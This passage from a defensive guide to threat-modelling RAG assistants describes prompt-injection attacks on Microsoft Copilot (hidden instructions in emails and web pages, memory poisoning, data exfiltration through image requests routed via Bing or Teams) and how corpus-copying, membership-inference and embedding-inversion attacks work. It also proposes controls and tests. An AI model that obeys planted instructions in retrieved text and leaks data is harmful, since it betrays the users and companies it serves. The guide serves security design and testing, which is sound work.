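Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The attack also began with one click on a link, and it used Copilot's ability to fetch web pages to send data out. A separate flaw does belong in group D. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by an attacker, hidden text in the page could write an instruction into Copilot's permanent memory. The instruction then affected every later conversation, even after a password change, until the user found and deleted it.

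*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, again using email. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, and Microsoft's injection defences again failed to stop them.

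| Disclosure | Entry point | What the victim had to do | Data in reach | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | An email that Copilot retrieved | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved emails and files | Microsoft patched it (CVE-2025-32711) |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link | Click once | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive | Microsoft patched it (CVE-2026-42824) |
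| CoSnitch, August 2026 | A link; for the memory flaw, a web page | Click once; for the memory flaw, ask for a summary | Chat history, Copilot's memory, and connected Gmail, Drive, Calendar and OneDrive | Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 (CVE-2026-24301) |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | An email that Copilot processed | Make an ordinary request | Emails, documents and financial data that the victim could open | Microsoft patched the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

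The term "zero-click" can be misleading, because both email attacks required somebody to use Copilot. Normal use was enough, so staff training would not have helped.

All four are demonstrations by companies that sell security products, and none describes a real victim. They are still stronger evidence than a laboratory attack because the target was a widely used product with its defences switched on. Customers had to wait for Microsoft to apply the fixes. Microsoft patched CoSnitch about eight months after it was reported. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* dates the reports of the ReLeak flaws to between 29 July and 20 August, so each flaw stayed open for at least four weeks.

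### Why blocking the way out kept failing

Microsoft's web pages already limited where a browser could load images from, but the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks got round the limit by using permitted Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on request. EchoLeak used a Microsoft Teams service, and SearchLeak used Bing. In both attacks, the browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker.

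In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it responds to such reports by looking for variants of the problem. Seventeen months later, one of the three ReLeak attacks also used an image address and Bing. Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made".

The other two attacks used features that EchoLeak had not, so each new feature that can trigger outside requests needs its own check. In one attack, Copilot created an Office file containing a link, and Microsoft's background software opened the link, even after the chat had ended. In the other, Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation stated that the code had no outbound access.

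Another defence failed because it ran too late. Copilot converted image tags to plain text only after finishing the answer, but the browser had already loaded SearchLeak's image while the answer was appearing. A3 describes the same mistake with a permission filter.

An approved list should therefore leave out any address that fetches other addresses on request. A company that builds its own assistant can go further and show no outside images, which inconveniences its staff very little.

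### What still works when the model is deceived

Microsoft divides defences into deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, and probabilistic ones, which make attacks less likely to succeed. Its guidance to designers on indirect prompt injection is to combine both and expect some attacks to succeed.

Probabilistic defences include instructions that tell the model to ignore commands in documents, classifiers such as Microsoft's Prompt Shields, and spotlighting, which marks outside text to help the model distinguish it from the user's request. The system can put random markers before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it. These defences take little effort to add and are worth having, but the model still processes the attacker's text and may follow instructions in it.

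Deterministic controls don't depend on the model's judgement. The simplest is to restrict which sources the assistant indexes. If it doesn't index outside email, a stranger's message cannot reach the model through search. This restriction makes the assistant much less useful, because staff want help with those messages. A reasonable compromise is to exclude outside email from general searches and include a message only when the user selects it.

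Separation is more precise. A context has every writer that its documents have:

writers(context) = W(d₁) ∪ W(d₂) ∪ … ∪ W(dₖ)

Here W(d) is the set of people who can write document d. The earlier rule for readers took the intersection of their sets, but the rule for writers takes the union, so each added document can add writers but never remove them. A single outsider among them makes the whole context untrustworthy. When the executive asks about the cost of leaving Leeds, the landlord becomes one of the writers of a context that also contains D3.

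The system can either refuse to combine outsiders' text with confidential text, or combine them and switch off every tool that sends data out. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach called information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits what it may affect.

The company could also have a separate model, with no tools or other documents, read the invoice and return only an amount and a date. Ordinary code would reject any other output. This check would block a sentence hidden in the invoice, but not a false amount.

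| Control | Planted instruction | Planted false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict who can write to the index | Stops excluded sources, but not a trusted supplier or a stolen account | The same |
| Limit what the asker's search can reach | Caps what a deceived model can reveal | No effect |
| Separate outsiders' text from confidential text | Leaves the model nothing secret to send | No effect |
| Block outbound routes | Keeps the secret inside, if the block covers every route | No effect |
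| Require a person's approval for messages and payments | Stops the action, if the person reads carefully | The same, if the person checks another source |
| Marking, classifiers and warnings to the model | Lower the likelihood | Little effect |

A block on outbound data must also cover ordinary messages, because the assistant's reply to an email can contain a disguised secret, as in the attack Bhatt and colleagues studied.

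The right-hand column shows why false facts need their own entry. The finance officer reads the wrong account number in her own chat window, so the attack can succeed without data leaving the system or access controls failing. To protect her, finance can keep suppliers' bank details in one separate record that the thief cannot write to, change them only after phoning a number it already holds, and have the assistant answer payment questions from that record alone.

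For less formal subjects, the system can limit how many chunks from one author enter a context. Chen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when more planted documents were retrieved. In the collection of 500,000 documents, planted documents filled all five places for 35 per cent of questions. An attacker with several accounts can evade the limit, so it only lowers the likelihood of a successful attack.

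### Entries D1 and D2

The test for case D1 has two parts because a broken outbound block can go unnoticed if the model happens to refuse. A tester should also find out what would happen if the model obeyed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | D1, Planted instruction in a retrieved document |
| Preconditions | The index holds text from people whom the company does not fully trust, and the assistant can display links or images, send messages, run code or use other tools |
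| Actor and permissions | The Leeds landlord. He writes the text of the invoice, has no account and sees no answers. He means to obtain confidential figures |
| Trigger | An executive asks what leaving Leeds will cost |
| Path through the pipeline | The company indexes the invoice with its hidden line; the search returns the invoice and the closure plan; both enter one context (point of failure); the model follows the hidden line; an image request carries the figure out |
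| Harm | The landlord learns the most that the company would pay for repairs, and the company pays more |
| Controls | Prevent: keep outsiders' text and confidential text in separate contexts. Limit: block outside images, links and network requests, and require approval for messages. Detect: log the source of every chunk and alert on requests to unknown addresses. Marking and classifiers lower the likelihood |
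| Test | Put a harmless instruction in a dummy supplier document and a canary in a dummy document for executives. Ask 20 questions that should retrieve both, 10 times each, from an executive's account. Fail if both reach one context while an outbound route is open. Then, as the user, ask the assistant to send the canary to a test server by every available route. Fail if the server receives it once without approval |
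| Evidence | Demonstrations against a deployed product: EchoLeak and ReLeak. Neither has a known victim |
| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the assistant gains a new source, tool or file format |

For case D2, finance is the owner because only finance can establish which account number is right.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | D2, Planted false fact in a retrieved document |
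| Preconditions | The assistant answers important questions from documents that outsiders or many employees can write, with no authoritative record to check |
| Actor and permissions | A thief who controls the landlord's email account. The thief can send invoices to the company, has no account on the assistant and sees no answers |
| Trigger | A finance officer asks, "Which account do we pay the Leeds rent into?" |
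| Path through the pipeline | The company indexes the false invoice as genuine (point of failure); the filter correctly admits it; it ranks above older invoices; the model gives the thief's account number |
| Harm | The company pays the thief and still owes the rent |
| Controls | Prevent: answer payment questions only from the supplier record, and confirm changes by phone. Limit: show the source and date of each fact, and cap the chunks from one author. Detect: report new documents that contradict the record, and sudden groups of similar documents |
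| Test | Create a dummy supplier with a correct record, then index five dummy invoices with a different account number. Ask for the number in 10 wordings, five times each. Fail if any answer gives the false number as correct. Repeat without the record, and fail if the assistant gives any number instead of sending the user to finance |
| Evidence | Laboratory attacks: PoisonedRAG on known questions, and Chen and colleagues on unseen questions in an index of two million documents. The payment example is reasoning from the design |
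| Owner | Finance, which keeps the supplier record |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company lets a new group of people add documents |

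## Copying or reconstructing the document store

Group E covers people who copy text out of the document store in bulk or find out what it contains, whereas group D covers outsiders who put text into it.

Suppose the company also indexes 4,000 short engineering reports that every engineer may read. An engineer about to join a competitor could open and save them one by one, but the document store would record 4,000 downloads under her name. If she gets the text from the assistant instead, the store records nothing, because the indexing account copied the reports months ago.

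*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 papers on RAG privacy and found that few state exactly which leak they protect against. The type of leak matters in group E because a control that stops one attack may have no effect on another.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | How researchers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying by repeated questions | An account and enough questions | Passages, often word for word | Different chunks leaked, as a share of the most the questions could return |
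| Membership inference | An account, and the document or a good idea of its contents | A yes or no about one document | Correct guesses, ideally with false alarms counted separately |
| Embedding inversion | A copy of the stored embeddings, and a model trained to reverse them | Approximate text, sometimes with names | Overlap with the original text, or the share of names recovered |

### Copying by repeated questions

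A question meant to copy the document store has one part that steers the search towards chunks the attacker hasn't seen and another that tells the model to repeat what it received. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the two parts separately. It ran six published attacks, with 200 questions each, on four document collections. The attackers saw only the answers and knew only the general subject of the collection.

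If each answer draws on k chunks, N questions can return at most k × N different ones. The main measures are:

coverage = different chunks retrieved / (k × N)

trigger rate = questions whose answer repeats a retrieved chunk / N

leakage = different chunks leaked / (k × N) ≈ coverage × trigger rate

An answer repeats a chunk if it contains more than half of the chunk's words in the same order.

The highest leakage, 88.3 per cent, came from an attack called PoR on emails from the energy company Enron, with Gemini 3 Flash as the answering model. With DeepSeek-V3, PoR still retrieved many new emails, but the model repeated them for only 12 per cent of questions, and leakage was 6.8 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 was still vulnerable to a different attack, which reached 64.4 per cent leakage.

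None of these figures is a share of the whole collection. With five chunks per answer, 200 questions could return at most 1,000 emails, so 88.3 per cent is about 883 emails, or 0.15 per cent of the 577,401 in the index. Small collections are much easier to copy. A longer run of PoR, apparently on 3,633 medical documents, covered 47 per cent of the collection after 1,000 questions and 84 per cent after 6,000. The collection of 4,000 engineering reports is closer in size to this one than to the email index.

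If the permission filter works, the engineer can retrieve only documents she is already allowed to open, so the harm comes from how much she can copy. Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 defence papers and found only 16 that consider this kind of attacker, an authorised user.

### Rerankers, rewriters and summarisers

Zhang and colleagues also added three common components to the pipeline to see how each affected copying.

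- A reranker (a reordering model) made no statistically significant difference.
- A query rewriter raised average coverage. It helped badly designed attacks most, because it turned poor questions into useful searches.
- A summariser, which condenses the chunks before the model answers, reduced leakage substantially. It also made the answers less faithful to the documents.

Among the systems tested, those that gave more faithful answers tended to leak more. A system that reproduces its sources accurately for an honest user can also do so for someone trying to copy the document store. Models that followed instructions better also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.58.

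A summariser is therefore a poor choice if its only purpose is to prevent copying. A study of knowledge graphs found that it is even less effective against someone who wants a particular fact.

### Copying a knowledge graph

In A4, software follows a graph's links past a permission boundary. A graph also creates new material to copy, because it gathers scattered facts into short entries about entities (people, places and things).

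Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built graphs from 5,000 Enron emails and 5,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They sent 250 questions aimed at particular information, each with a command to list the retrieved entities and relationships in full. The results below are for the Qwen-Turbo model.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
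|---|---|---|
| Enron: retrieved entities that appeared in the answer | 10.2% | 73.6% |
| Enron: personal details extracted, such as phone numbers | 48 | 727 |
| Healthcare: retrieved entities that appeared in the answer | 22.9% | 68.6% |
| Healthcare: targeted items extracted | 207 | 201 |

The graph made little difference in the healthcare test (last row). The researchers suggest that graphs are especially good at isolating separate details such as phone numbers, but a success in this test was a passage of at least 20 tokens about a named disease, and ordinary chunks supply those just as well.

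The 73.6 per cent is an average share of what each question retrieved, not of the whole graph. On the healthcare data, the attack had revealed about 5 per cent of all entities after 50 questions and 27 per cent after 250.

The comparison also favours ordinary RAG, because the researchers designed their command for graphs and used it on both systems. When they simply asked GraphRAG to repeat its context, entity leakage on Enron fell from 73.6 to 1.0 per cent. An attack designed for ordinary RAG might have narrowed the gap by extracting more from that system. The study is good evidence that people can copy a graph, but weaker evidence that graphs are several times more dangerous than ordinary RAG.

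Summarising the retrieved material reduced leakage from random questions. It failed against targeted questions and sometimes made them more effective, because the summary kept exactly the information the attacker wanted. Instructing the model not to reveal sensitive information had little effect.

### Testing whether a document is present

Suppose HR offers managers an assistant that gives advice based on past complaints. Managers can't open the complaints, and the designers have told the model to answer only in general terms. One manager suspects that someone on his team has complained about him. He describes the incident in detail, asks what usually happens next, and compares the answer with the answer he gets for an invented incident.

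This is membership inference, which the map of adversaries defined as a guessing game about one document. Mu and colleagues explain that it works because answers tend to be more accurate, more consistent and made up of more predictable words when the document is in the collection. The attacker can set a threshold for any of these. Liu, Zhang and Wang list other methods, such as asking the assistant to fill in missing words or to solve a riddle whose answer is only in the document. *E-MIA* (2026) points out that none of the document's text has to appear in an answer. The attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) needs very few questions.

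A score for such an attack means little without its false alarms. Say the manager's test detects 90 per cent of real complaints and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of other cases. If he began with a 10 per cent suspicion, a positive result raises it only to:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

That could still be enough for him to start treating someone badly, and half the time he would be punishing a person for a complaint that doesn't exist.

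Pre-filtering prevents most of this, because the complaint then can't affect the text of the manager's answers. The risk arises mainly when designers deliberately let an assistant use documents that its users can't open, as HR did here.

### Rebuilding text from embeddings

The remaining attack bypasses the assistant. An embedding looks like meaningless numbers, so a company may store its index less carefully than the documents. Someone who copies the index files can try to turn the numbers back into text. The best-known tool for this, Vec2Text, works by repeated correction:

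1. It guesses a text.
2. It embeds the guess.
3. It compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. It rewrites the guess to bring the two closer, then repeats the process.

Deleting a document may not remove its embedding. The links in an HNSW index run through every stored item, so databases often mark an item as deleted instead of removing it. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in ChromaDB and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the deleted articles, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the database's files. They also recovered embeddings from FAISS, whose HNSW index has no delete function. For Weaviate, they could show only that the files grew after the deletion.

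The rebuilt text was scored with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The rebuilt versions of the deleted articles scored 0.207, so the attack produced rough fragments. Fragments can still identify people. In 98 biographies of living people, the attack recovered 25.5 per cent of the names and 46.4 per cent of the places.

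The zero that the researchers report for encrypted embeddings makes the score of 0.207 look more impressive than it is. When they added enough random noise to destroy an embedding completely, the rebuilt text still scored 0.073. They treat this as leakage that the noise failed to remove, but it more likely reflects the ordinary overlap between any two pieces of fluent English. The recovered names are therefore better evidence of leakage than the score is.

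The standard inversion model did much worse on real clinical notes, scoring 0.009, so there was almost nothing for a defence to prevent. Liu and colleagues warn that a low score in such a test reflects a weak attacker. After Chakraborttii and colleagues trained the model on medical text and improved how it chose its words, the score rose to 0.232. That figure may be too high, because it covers only the records they retained from a collection of 100 notes, some of which they had used in training. Even so, the increase is large enough that 0.009 can't be treated as a sign of safety.

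The attacker also needs an inversion model that suits the embeddings. When the researchers tried to invert embeddings from OpenAI, the score was 0.020. They argue that the exact embedding model doesn't matter, because their rebuilt texts also scored as similar to the originals when compared using other models, but that test did not invert those models' embeddings. An attacker who keeps a stolen copy of the index could still invert it later if a better tool appears.

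### Where retrieval reduces leaks

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and attackers can sometimes get them to repeat it. RAG can make this kind of leak less likely. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tried to extract contact details from three open models whose training text included Enron emails. The system retrieved only Wikipedia passages, which contained none of those details.

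Over ten-turn conversations, retrieval reduced disclosure by 74 to 83 per cent when the system cleared the conversation history before each turn, but by only 26 to 38 per cent when it kept the full history. Keeping one earlier turn raised disclosure to about the same level as keeping the full history.

Most of the reduction did not depend on the passages being relevant. With the history cleared, random passages of the same length produced at least 91 per cent of it, so the extra text itself probably interfered with the models' recall of what they had memorised.

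This benefits the people whose details are in the training data, but it doesn't protect the engineering reports, because the assistant retrieves those and passes them to the model. The models were also older and had no chat training, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

### What each control protects

Beyond a permission filter, the company has to choose controls according to the attack.

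**Rate limits** slow down copying. At 50 questions a day, the 6,000-question run would take 120 days, although 1,000 questions would take only 20. Limiting how many different chunks an account can retrieve is better than limiting questions, because an engineer working on one project keeps returning to the same reports, while a copier tries to avoid repeats. Neither limit will stop a membership test that needs five questions.

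**Filters on questions and answers** stop crude attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a model that screened questions cut leakage from five of the six attacks to below 1 per cent. When they disguised the request to copy as an ordinary task, leakage rose to as much as 59.6 per cent. Adding a filter that blocked answers too similar to the retrieved text reduced this to 26.5 per cent. Such a filter also blocks a legitimate request for the travel policy's exact wording and, as in A3, can miss a paraphrase.

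**Differential privacy** limits how much any one document can affect the output. A randomised system M has this property with privacy budget ε if, for any two collections D and D′ that differ by one document and any set of outputs S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Some versions also allow a tiny probability of failure. The definition directly limits membership inference. If the document is equally likely to be present or absent, no attacker can guess correctly more often than e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This limit is 52.5 per cent when ε is 0.1, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 99.995 per cent when it is 10, so a large privacy budget guarantees almost no protection.

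Each answer also uses some of the budget. In the simplest accounting, 100 answers at 0.1 each use a total of 10. Liu and colleagues describe a system that answers hundreds of questions within a budget of about 10 by permanently withdrawing each document once its share is used up. Staff would lose their most useful documents first.

The effect also depends on where the system adds the noise. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) compared methods on European human rights cases, using the Qwen3-4B model.

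| Method | Leakage | Answer quality (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.3% | 97.3 |
| Differential privacy in the choice of words, ε = 1 | 2.8% | 88.4 |
| Differential privacy in the embeddings, ε = 1 | 25.4% | 85.3 |
| Random projection | 2.1% | 95.4 |

Adding noise to the embeddings probably failed because the model still received the retrieved text unchanged. Random projection, the researchers' own method, multiplies every embedding by the same secret random matrix. It has no formal guarantee and also leaves that text unchanged, so it is hard to see why it would prevent copying while keeping the answers so accurate. The researchers assumed in their test that the system blocks any question repeated more than 10 times. A company should test the method on its own data before relying on it.

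**Encryption** protects stored files. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that encrypts both text and embeddings, and decrypts a user's collection before each search. A thief who copies the disk can't read the data as long as the keys stay in secure hardware. Encryption doesn't stop the departing engineer, because the system decrypts the reports for her. Decrypting a whole collection for every question would also become slow as the collection grew.

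**Rebuilding the index** without the deleted items removes them from the new files but not from backups. It took Chakraborttii and colleagues 2.25 seconds in their 500-record test. They prefer to encrypt deleted embeddings and destroy the key, which took 2.5 milliseconds. Search then found 90.4 per cent of the right results instead of all of them, because the encrypted items stayed in the index.

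The paper's comparison is uneven because it judges rebuilding by a copy the attacker made before the rebuild, but encryption by the files as they stood afterwards. As described, the method encrypts an embedding only when it is deleted, so an earlier backup would be readable in both cases. Destroying a key makes the embeddings in old backups unreadable only if the company encrypted them from the start and kept the key out of those backups.

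| Control | Copying by questions | Membership inference | Embedding inversion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Slow it | Little effect | No effect | Interrupts heavy users |
| Question and answer filters | Stop crude attempts | Little effect | No effect | Block honest quotation |
| Differential privacy | Limits it while the budget lasts | Caps the attacker's accuracy | Works only with noise that ruins the search | Worse answers, withdrawn documents |
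| Encryption of stored data | No effect | No effect | Prevents it while the keys are safe | Key management, slower search |
| Index rebuilding | No effect | No effect on live documents | Removes deleted items, but not from backups | Computing time |

For this company, limiting how many different chunks can be retrieved and using encryption from the start are the best value. Differential privacy is worth considering for the HR assistant, but keeping the complaints out of it would be simpler and safer.

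### Entries E1 to E3

The limit in E1's test is an example. The company should set its own after measuring how many different chunks its busiest honest users retrieve.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E1, Corpus copied by repeated questions |
| Preconditions | Users can search a valuable collection, and the system does not limit how much of it one account retrieves |
| Actor and permissions | An engineer who may read 4,000 reports and is leaving for a competitor. She cannot write to the index and sees only her own answers. A thief with her login session could do the same |
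| Trigger | Her script sends thousands of questions, each asking for the exact text of the sources |
| Path through the pipeline | Each search correctly returns reports she may read; the system does not track the total (point of failure); the model repeats the text; the script saves it |
| Harm | A competitor gets years of engineering work, and the document store has no record of the downloads |
| Controls | Prevent: restrict each role to the collections it needs. Limit: cap the different chunks an account can retrieve in a day. Detect: alert on accounts that keep retrieving new chunks, and on groups of accounts that do so together |
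| Test | Index 1,000 one-chunk dummy documents, each with its own canary. Ask for the exact text of each from one account. Fail if more than 100 canaries appear in the answers before the system blocks the account. Then replay a week of questions from the busiest honest users, and fail if the cap stops any of them |
| Evidence | Laboratory attacks by Zhang and colleagues on ordinary RAG, and by Liu, Zhang and Wang on knowledge graphs |
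| Owner | The team that develops the assistant |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company adds a valuable collection or a programming interface |

The test for E2 compares two indexes, so that a reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a single answer sounds suspicious.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | E2, Presence of a document revealed |
| Preconditions | The assistant answers from documents that its users may not open, and the existence of a document is sensitive |
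| Actor and permissions | A manager who may ask for advice but cannot open complaints or write to the index. He sees his own answers and knows details of the incident |
| Trigger | He describes the incident and compares the answer with one about an invented incident |
| Path through the pipeline | The search returns the complaint although he may not read it (point of failure); it enters the context; the answer is noticeably more specific |
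| Harm | The manager retaliates against the person who complained, or against someone who didn't |
| Controls | Prevent: leave complaints out of the index and use general guidance that HR has written. Limit: use differential privacy with a small budget. Detect: flag repeated questions about the same incident |
| Test | Build two test indexes that differ only by one dummy complaint, and confirm that an HR account can retrieve it. Ask 40 different questions of both from a manager's account. Show a reviewer each pair of answers in random order. Fail if the reviewer identifies the index with the complaint 27 or more times, which guessing would achieve about 2 per cent of the time |
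| Evidence | Laboratory attacks, including *E-MIA* and *Five Queries Are Enough*. The HR example is reasoning from the design |
| Owner | HR, which decides what the assistant may use |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if HR adds a new type of case file |

The test for E3 looks for the embeddings themselves, because a poor reconstruction may reflect only a poor inversion model.

| Field | Entry |
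|---|---|
| Identifier | E3, Text rebuilt from live or deleted embeddings |
| Preconditions | Index files or backups hold readable embeddings, and people who may not open the documents can copy those files |
| Actor and permissions | A contractor who maintains backups. He has no account on the assistant and cannot write to the live index, but can read the backup files |
| Trigger | He copies an index backup after HR has deleted a former employee's file |
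| Path through the pipeline | The database marks the file's embeddings as deleted but keeps them (point of failure); the backup includes them; an inversion model rebuilds part of the text |
| Harm | The contractor learns personal details that the company told the former employee it had erased |
| Controls | Prevent: encrypt embeddings before storing them, and keep the keys in a separate system. Limit: rebuild the index after deletions, and set an expiry date for backups. Detect: log every copy of the index files |
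| Test | Index 100 dummy documents and save their embeddings. Delete 50 through the normal procedure. After the company's deadline for erasure, search the index files and every remaining backup for the saved embeddings. Fail if any of the 50 is readable, or if any of the others is readable without a key |
| Evidence | Laboratory recovery by Chakraborttii and colleagues from two databases. The quality of the rebuilt text varies widely with the inversion model |
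| Owner | The team that runs the index |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the company changes its database, embedding model or backup system |

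## Using the library in a design review

The library's 15 entries describe failures that many RAG systems share. In a design review, reviewers apply the entries to one system, preferably before it is built, and record a decision on each.

### When to hold a review

A review takes several people away from other work, so a company should agree in advance which changes call for one. *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk*, from AWS, gives three examples: a feature that significantly changes data flows, a change to authentication, authorisation or logging, and new information about threats. Wäspi (2025) reports in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* that OWASP also includes security incidents. In a RAG system, five kinds of change deserve a review because each can alter who reads, writes or observes something on the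 map.

| Change | Example | Entries to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New source | The index takes in suppliers' invoices | B1, C1, C3, D1, D2, E1 |
| New user group | Contractors get accounts | A2, B1, E1, E2 |
| Changed retriever | A second model reorders the results | A1 to A4, B2, B3 |
| Shared outputs | The assistant drafts emails | C2, D1 |
| New tools | The assistant can run code | A2, D1 |

A new version of the language model can make an instruction or a classifier less effective, so reviewers reopen the entries that rely on the model's behaviour, such as C1 and C3, even though the new version gives nobody new access.

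### Who attends and what they bring

The meeting needs the people who run the index, the assistant's developers, the owner of any new source, someone from the group that will use the assistant, and a security specialist. It also needs someone with the authority to refuse a feature, because otherwise the group can only make suggestions. AWS recommends that the people closest to building and running the system own the threat model, with support from the security team.

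Before the meeting, the developers update the data-flow map. AWS also asks for the business context, the main design decisions and the reasons for them, and the assumptions about how the system will authenticate when it fetches data from other systems. One such assumption for the company's assistant is that every search carries the user's identity. Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify it.

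The written material deserves as much care as the diagram. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with 98 participants, described in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the experiment's main finding was that descriptions of the system and of the threats sometimes help people more than the diagram does when they check whether an analysis is complete.

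### Choosing the entries

Suppose the company's developers propose a new version of the assistant, which would answer 50,000 questions a day. They want it to:

- search suppliers' invoices and the 4,000 engineering reports as well as the existing documents
- send the top 20 results to an outside supplier's model for reordering, then remove any that the asker may not read, using permissions copied each night
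- draft email replies
- show links and images in its answers
- advise managers on staff problems by drawing on past complaints.

The group should spend the first 20 minutes on "What can go wrong?" without opening the library. Labunets, Massacci and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals about threat catalogues for *A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (2023). One of them found a catalogue "more useful when used in retrospect, to check what you thought".

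The group then selects entries by answering yes-or-no questions, counting "don't know" as yes. Some existing tools similarly suggest stock threats based on the types of component on a diagram and the trust boundaries that data crosses (*ThreatForest*, 2026). The questions below cover what the design does and leave out most of its planned controls, because a filter that hasn't been built is no reason to skip an entry.

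| Question | If yes, consider | Answer for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Do permitted readers differ across the documents in one index? | A2, A3, B1 | Yes |
| Does the search use copied permissions or group lists? | A1 | Yes, copied nightly |
| Does the software follow links from retrieved text to other text? | A4 | No |
| Does a filter use the question's wording to decide who may have an answer? | B2 | No |
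| Does the system use labels to withhold text? | B3 | No |
| Can one answer draw on several documents? | C1, C3 | Yes |
| Can anyone except the asker read an answer, a draft or a reasoning trace? | C2 | Yes, email recipients |
| Can outsiders or many employees add or change text? | D1, D2 | Yes, suppliers |
| Is the collection worth copying? | E1 | Yes, the engineering reports |
| Does the assistant use documents that its users may not open? | E2 | Yes, complaints |
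| Can people who may not open the documents copy the index or its backups? | E3 | Yes, a contractor |

These answers rule out A4 and B2. B3 doesn't apply as written either, because the system has no sensitivity labels, but it still raises a useful question. A chunk could lose its copied ACL just as it could lose a label, and nobody at the meeting knows whether the filter would then admit it.

### Ranking by impact and likelihood

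Thirteen entries now need decisions, and the group should start with the worst. The traditional method multiplies each risk's impact score by its likelihood score. Microsoft advises teams to set priorities by impact alone and use likelihood to choose the type of response. People can handle rare, severe failures through escalation and manual review, while frequent failures need automated controls.

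The two methods can produce very different rankings. The scores here are invented and run from 1 to 5. Likelihood breaks ties in the last column.

| Case | Impact | Likelihood | Product | Order by product | Order by impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3: a late filter reveals the Leeds plan | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| C3: the assistant gives an old expenses deadline | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| D1: the landlord obtains a confidential figure | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
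| E2: a manager finds out about a complaint | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Multiplying the scores ranks a missed expenses claim above retaliation against an employee. Part of the problem is that an impact of 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 2, so the product has no clear meaning.

Multiplication works better with real quantities:

expected leaks a day = questions a day × share of questions that leak

At 50,000 questions a day, a leak rate of 0.2 per cent means 100 leaks a day. Budigi and Sirigiri measured that rate between tenants before they added row-level security. At one leak in a million questions, the company would expect one every 20 days, or about 18 a year. Microsoft's warning that a one-in-a-million failure may happen thousands of times a day applies only to services with billions of interactions.

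The leak rate and the number of questions must also refer to the same set of questions. If only 500 of the 50,000 daily questions come near a restricted document, and 0.2 per cent of those 500 cause a leak, the company should expect one leak a day.

A correct calculation can still mislead when the harm happens only once. At 100 leaks a day, somebody in Leeds finds out about the closure within minutes. At one a day, somebody probably finds out by the end of the second day, so cutting the rate a hundredfold gains the company very little time. If each leak exposed a different employee's salary, the same cut would prevent 99 per cent of the harm.

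Ranking by impact also has a weakness, because people can always imagine a worse outcome and push their favourite threat to the top. The evidence field in each entry helps limit such claims.

AWS also mentions starting with the control that addresses the most threats. In this library, that is a permission check on every chunk before any model reads it, which helps with A1 to A4, B2 and E2. This is a sensible way to schedule the work once the group has decided what it can't tolerate.

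### Guarantees and lower odds

Some controls guarantee a result and others only make harm less likely, as with the defences against planted instructions. Shostack calls the best available defences for language models "probabilistic, rather than reliable", so any guarantee has to come from software outside the model and holds only under certain assumptions.

The group should write down each guarantee with its assumptions.

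| Control | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Live permission check on each chunk | No model reads a chunk that the asker may not open | Every route uses the check and passes on the right identity |
| Recipient check on drafts | No draft uses a document that a named recipient may not read | The list of recipients is complete, and nobody forwards the email |
| Payment answers from one supplier record | A false invoice can't change the account number in an answer | The thief can't edit the record |
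| Encrypted embeddings | A copied backup is unreadable | The keys are stored elsewhere |

If a guarantee depends on five independent assumptions and each has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 95 per cent. Each assumption therefore needs an owner and a test. None of these guarantees covers a mistake in the permissions, as in B1.

A control may also guarantee less than people expect. For example, a daily cap on different chunks slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

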